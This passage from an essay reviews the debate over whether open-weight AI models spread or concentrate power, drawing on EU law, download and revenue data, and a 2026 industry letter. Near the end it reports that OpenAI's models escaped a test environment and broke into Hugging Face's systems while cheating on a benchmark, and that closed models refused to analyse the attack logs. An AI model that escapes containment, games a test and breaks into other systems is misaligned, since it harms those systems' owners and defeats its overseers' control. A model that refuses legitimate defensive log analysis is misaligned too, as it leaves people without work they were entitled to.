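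Researchers in AI governance also debated these questions. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues treated access to a model as only one part of democratising AI, alongside a say in how companies govern it and a share of the profits. They also argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release. Eiras and colleagues were more favourable, concluding in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) that the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

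Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed the test of marginal risk, thought that open models redistribute one important kind of power. When only a few companies control models, those companies decide what content the models may produce. People who can download and adapt a model can make some of those decisions themselves. This transfers power even if Nvidia sells as many chips as before, and Widder and colleagues give it too little weight. The debate is also taught at Aalborg University, where a course page lists the 2023 paper as required reading and includes a question about whether Danish public bodies should favour open source AI when they buy systems.

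### What changed in Nature

The revised version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), appeared on 27 November 2024. It kept the central argument about resources but dropped the case study of OpenAI and the claim-by-claim discussion of policy. These cuts removed some of the weaker material, including the question that the senators had already answered, but also most of the direct engagement with people who disagreed.

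The *Nature* article adds Nvidia's large share of the chip market as evidence of concentration, and adds access to customers to the things a model release does not provide. Its example is Mistral, a French start-up known for open-weight models, which agreed in 2024 to distribute its models through Microsoft's cloud. The deal shows that a firm able to train good models may still want a large company's help to sell them. It is weaker evidence of control, because a start-up can use a large distributor and remain independent, as many software companies do.

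The article is also clearer about remedies, saying that openness will probably achieve little unless governments also enforce antitrust law and protect privacy. Antitrust enforcement could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models or buying rivals. Privacy law could limit the advantage of companies that collect data from hundreds of millions of users, though strict rules might also make it harder for newcomers to assemble a dataset.

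The new title overstates the argument. It would be odd to call a system such as EleutherAI's GPT-Neo closed because few people can afford to build another. The 2023 paper acknowledged that a few systems were about as open as their makers could make them.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and must provide the weights and the code for training and running the model. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must provide enough information about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

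In an online discussion hosted by the initiative, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a participant quoted a summary of how this should work. The developer should release the data if possible. If not, it should say where to obtain the data and supply the code for preparing it. If that is also impossible, it should describe the data well enough for others to reproduce the set. The participant objected that the categories of "private" data and data available for a fee leave plenty of room for bad-faith compliance.

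Both sides have a reasonable case. BLOOM's makers had to withhold more than half of their datasets, and a strict rule would have penalised them for respecting licences and people's privacy. But an auditor cannot tell from a description of private data whether it includes a particular person's medical record. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) proposes that the law consider the openness of each component separately instead of applying a single yes-or-no test.

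### Open models under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the label "open source" now has legal consequences. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) explained that the Parliament's spring 2023 draft of the AI Act exempted some open source components but not foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. The final Act, which Osborne's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) dates to 1 August 2024, treats finished systems and general-purpose models separately.

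Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open source licences, but the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots. The legal scholar Iana Kazeeva criticises the Act for not defining open source systems precisely.

For general-purpose models, Article 53 gives open developers a smaller concession. If they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, they do not have to draw up technical documentation or give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, so inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the exclusion as largely formal.

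Models that pose "systemic risk" get no exemption from either duty. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a release of that size would face the full set of duties even under an open licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence also does not count as open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's did. The lobbying that worried Widder, West and Whittaker therefore achieved much less than a general exemption.

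Talat's concern still partly applies, because the second duty that open developers are exempt from is meant to inform downstream firms. A small company building on an open model can inspect the weights and read the data summary, but it has no right under that provision to the fuller explanation that a closed developer would owe it.

The rules on payment could also work against smaller developers. Orrick notes that developers lose the lighter treatment if they make money from the system in other ways, including through technical support. Several small open AI companies make their living by selling support. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

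## Open models and market power in 2025 and 2026

When Widder, West and Whittaker wrote in 2023, the best-known open models came from Meta. By the summer of 2026, the strongest models that anyone could download came from Chinese companies, and American businesses were building products on them. The companies that make open models are now mostly different from those that own the computers or collect the revenue, so the paper's claims about each group need to be checked separately.

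### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the start-up's R1 model shocked investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, another start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. The gap is wider for some work. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

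In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attributes the trend to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, which no American open-weight model matched at the price. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It adds that neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

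The chairs compare this with the cheap network equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. They call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Their argument is close to Widder and colleagues', with the Chinese state in place of American technology companies, and it exaggerates the dependence in the same way. Airbnb can keep running its current version of Qwen even if Alibaba never releases another. But replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one it had built into a larger system.

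The chairs also say that much of China's progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They mean distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Llama 2's licence prohibited this. If the chairs are right, Chinese developers would fall further behind without closed models to learn from. But the chairs are campaigning for penalties on extraction, and their claim doesn't establish how much of the progress came from distillation.

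More companies, including some start-ups, can now train a model close to the frontier than in 2023, so power over model-making has spread, but not very far. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one account, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Anyone waiting for the next strong open model therefore depends on a few firms in one country, any of which could stop releasing its weights.

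### Downloads from Hugging Face

The 2023 paper had no data linking releases to market shares. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) supplied some for open models, based on 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

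They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1. Two companies with 80% and 20% of a market score 0.68, and if the smaller one grows to 40%, the score falls to 0.52.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of model downloads. Their share then collapsed, and concentration fell as hobbyists and online communities adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion. Concentration began rising again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Those two developers took 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. China's share of those downloads was 17.1%, and the United States' was 15.8%.

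The national figures are rough because they seem to be based on who uploaded each file. Groups that convert other people's models to run on ordinary hardware accounted for more than 22% of these downloads, so a converted Llama could count as the work of an online community. When Longpre and colleagues credited the original developer instead, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from 20% to more than half.

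That is good evidence against the idea that openness must concentrate the market for open models, but weaker evidence about large language models, because a download of a tiny image classifier counts as much as a download of DeepSeek's largest model. The median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million weights. Among language models, Alibaba has taken over much of Meta's former position. UC Today reports that in February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, by 942 million downloads to 476 million. Any free work that outside developers do for model companies is now largely for Alibaba.

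### Chips and data centres

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, cite an estimate that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than 1% of American GDP. Very few organisations can take part in spending on that scale.

Meanwhile, models of any given capability have become much cheaper to use. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. The paper's argument about compute hardly applies to the many useful models that don't need a data centre. For example, Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

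Lower prices need not reduce total spending, because customers buy more. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to AI developers. Vercel reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that tokens rose by 59% and spending by 37% in July 2026, even though the average price fell. One month of data from one company is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Widder, West and Whittaker's view that the owners of the computers used for AI profit as AI spreads.

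The paper tends to combine the claim that openness enriches the owners of computers with the claim that it enriches the company that made the model. Airbnb's use of Qwen shows that the first can be true without the second, because Airbnb pays whoever supplies its servers but doesn't pay Alibaba for the model. MongoDB complained about the same thing when cloud companies profited from its database. Alibaba may still gain in other ways, and the House chairs say Chinese developers have begun to make money from their releases.

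A model's maker also has less power to raise prices if other companies can host the model. Nagle and Yue attribute the low price of open models to competition among such hosts. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output. Customers who objected could look for another company hosting the same weights.

### Users and revenue

Longpre and colleagues write that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Both figures come from Nagle and Yue, who used data only from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. The data excluded chatbot subscriptions and models that people ran on their own machines. It covered May to September 2025, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

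Closed models account for 80% of tokens and cost about six times as much per token as open models, so they receive about 96% of the revenue. If an open token costs $1, 80 closed tokens bring in $480 and 20 open tokens bring in $20.

Nagle and Yue were puzzled that so many customers paid more for closed models, because open models usually matched them on benchmarks within months. They estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They suggest that the costs of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models may explain why customers didn't. These explanations would support the *Nature* article's point that releasing a model does not provide access to customers. But buyers may also care about qualities that benchmarks don't measure, in which case much of the saving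 is imaginary. The estimate is also a very large extrapolation from 1% of the market.

The usage figure is out of date. The investor Tunguz puts open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a 2026 snapshot, counting only tokens from models he could classify. On Vercel's gateway, their share rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record of 62% on 22 August.

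Revenue has moved much less. In July open-weight models received 8.6% of spending on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, received 65%. (Vercel counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight, leaving out Qwen, and it values all usage at list prices.)

Even with a small share of revenue, open models could weaken closed developers by forcing them to cut prices. There is some sign of this at the cheap end of the market, but not at the top. Between June and July, Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average for other developers. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably pay more because they think Claude does difficult work better, not because of technical lock-in. If so, Anthropic's advantage lies in staying a few months ahead, which fits the paper's emphasis on the resources needed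 to build the next model.

Most American businesses still buy directly from closed developers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Investors have also favored closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

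### The r/LocalLLaMA study

Market shares leave out what people gain from running a model themselves. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who do this. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and analysed 134 of the most discussed.

Lee and colleagues accept Widder, West and Whittaker's point that openness does not democratise AI, but argue that users still gain valuable control over their data and the computers that process it. One forum member used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. Another complained that a company's unannounced API changes had broken their workflows, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy of a model.

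The evidence on cost is mixed. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, because the $20 leaves out the price of the machine.

The study also weakens the claim that outsiders work for free for Meta. When the maker of a model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, other forum members donated the compute and shared the results. Much of the forum's effort went into tools such as llama.cpp, which runs models from many developers and so helps Meta's competitors too. Members knew that companies had selfish reasons for releasing models and mostly didn't mind.

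These were enthusiasts, and the most popular threads may not represent even them. Ordinary developers find open models harder to use. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames poor tools and support. The most common complaint about open models, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which also partly supports the 2023 paper.

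### Training data and the Swiss public model

Disclosure has worsened as open-weight models have improved. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none disclosed the training data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Mozilla has an interest in the subject because it makes open source software and campaigns for open AI, but the finding is unfavorable to the models it promotes. Mozilla also muddles the standard it applied by printing the ten conditions of the older software definition, which do not cover training data.

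Longpre and colleagues found a similar trend. Models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects a shift in downloads from small models that classify text to large ones that generate it. Either way, an auditor in 2025 could search the training data of a smaller share of the models in use.

Widder and colleagues argued that even the most open systems depend on resources that large companies control. The Swiss model Apertus is a useful test of that claim. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A government had already supplied the compute for BLOOM, and Apertus makes it harder to dismiss that as a rare exception. The government still depends on a supplier for its chips, but no technology company had to approve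 the project or rent out its data centre.

Apertus has not shown that such a model can compete for users. None of Mozilla's sixteen notable releases disclosed enough about its data, so Apertus evidently wasn't among them. It may still be more useful than a stronger Chinese model to a researcher who needs to know what went into a model's training. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that science and society need models of this kind.

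### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. The first signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

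Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which lists the later signatories, argues that open weights keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It calls the models "open weight" rather than open source, which avoids the Open Source Initiative's complaint about Llama 2. But it begins with the open source pioneers of the 1980s and suggests that open weights will bring similar benefits. Widder and colleagues objected to this comparison in 2023.

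Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips whichever model a customer chooses, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and DoorDash was already using Chinese models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they also sell mostly closed models but signed within days.

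Scott argues that the letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and leave corporate power intact. Whittaker (2026) had made a broader case in February in *Open Source*, accusing the promoters of open AI of "narrative arbitrage", or borrowing the good reputation of open source software for something that works differently. She argues that open models do not challenge large companies' control of infrastructure, distribution and technical standards.

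Whittaker rates the practical value of open models more highly than she did in the 2023 paper. She says that running a model on your own premises may be necessary for confidentiality, and that access to training data is very useful. Signal itself uses a small open model to find and blur faces in photographs without sending the photographs anywhere. Her claim that large language models cannot run on a user's device is too strong, since members of r/LocalLLaMA were already using an app that ran small ones on phones.

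The signatories say open weights protect customers from lock-in and let defenders study attacks with capable models. Those arguments don't depend on the signatories' motives. That July, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself.

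The signatories' claim about competition is only partly right. Open weights can create some competition for Nvidia and the large cloud companies because they let many companies host the same model, including Cerebras, which makes its own chips. But they do not give a new developer the money to train a rival to Claude. The signatories ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, which would help with the cost of training but would also bring business to the signatories that sell chips and cloud services. They do not ask for the antitrust enforcement that Widder, Whittaker and West called for in *Nature*.
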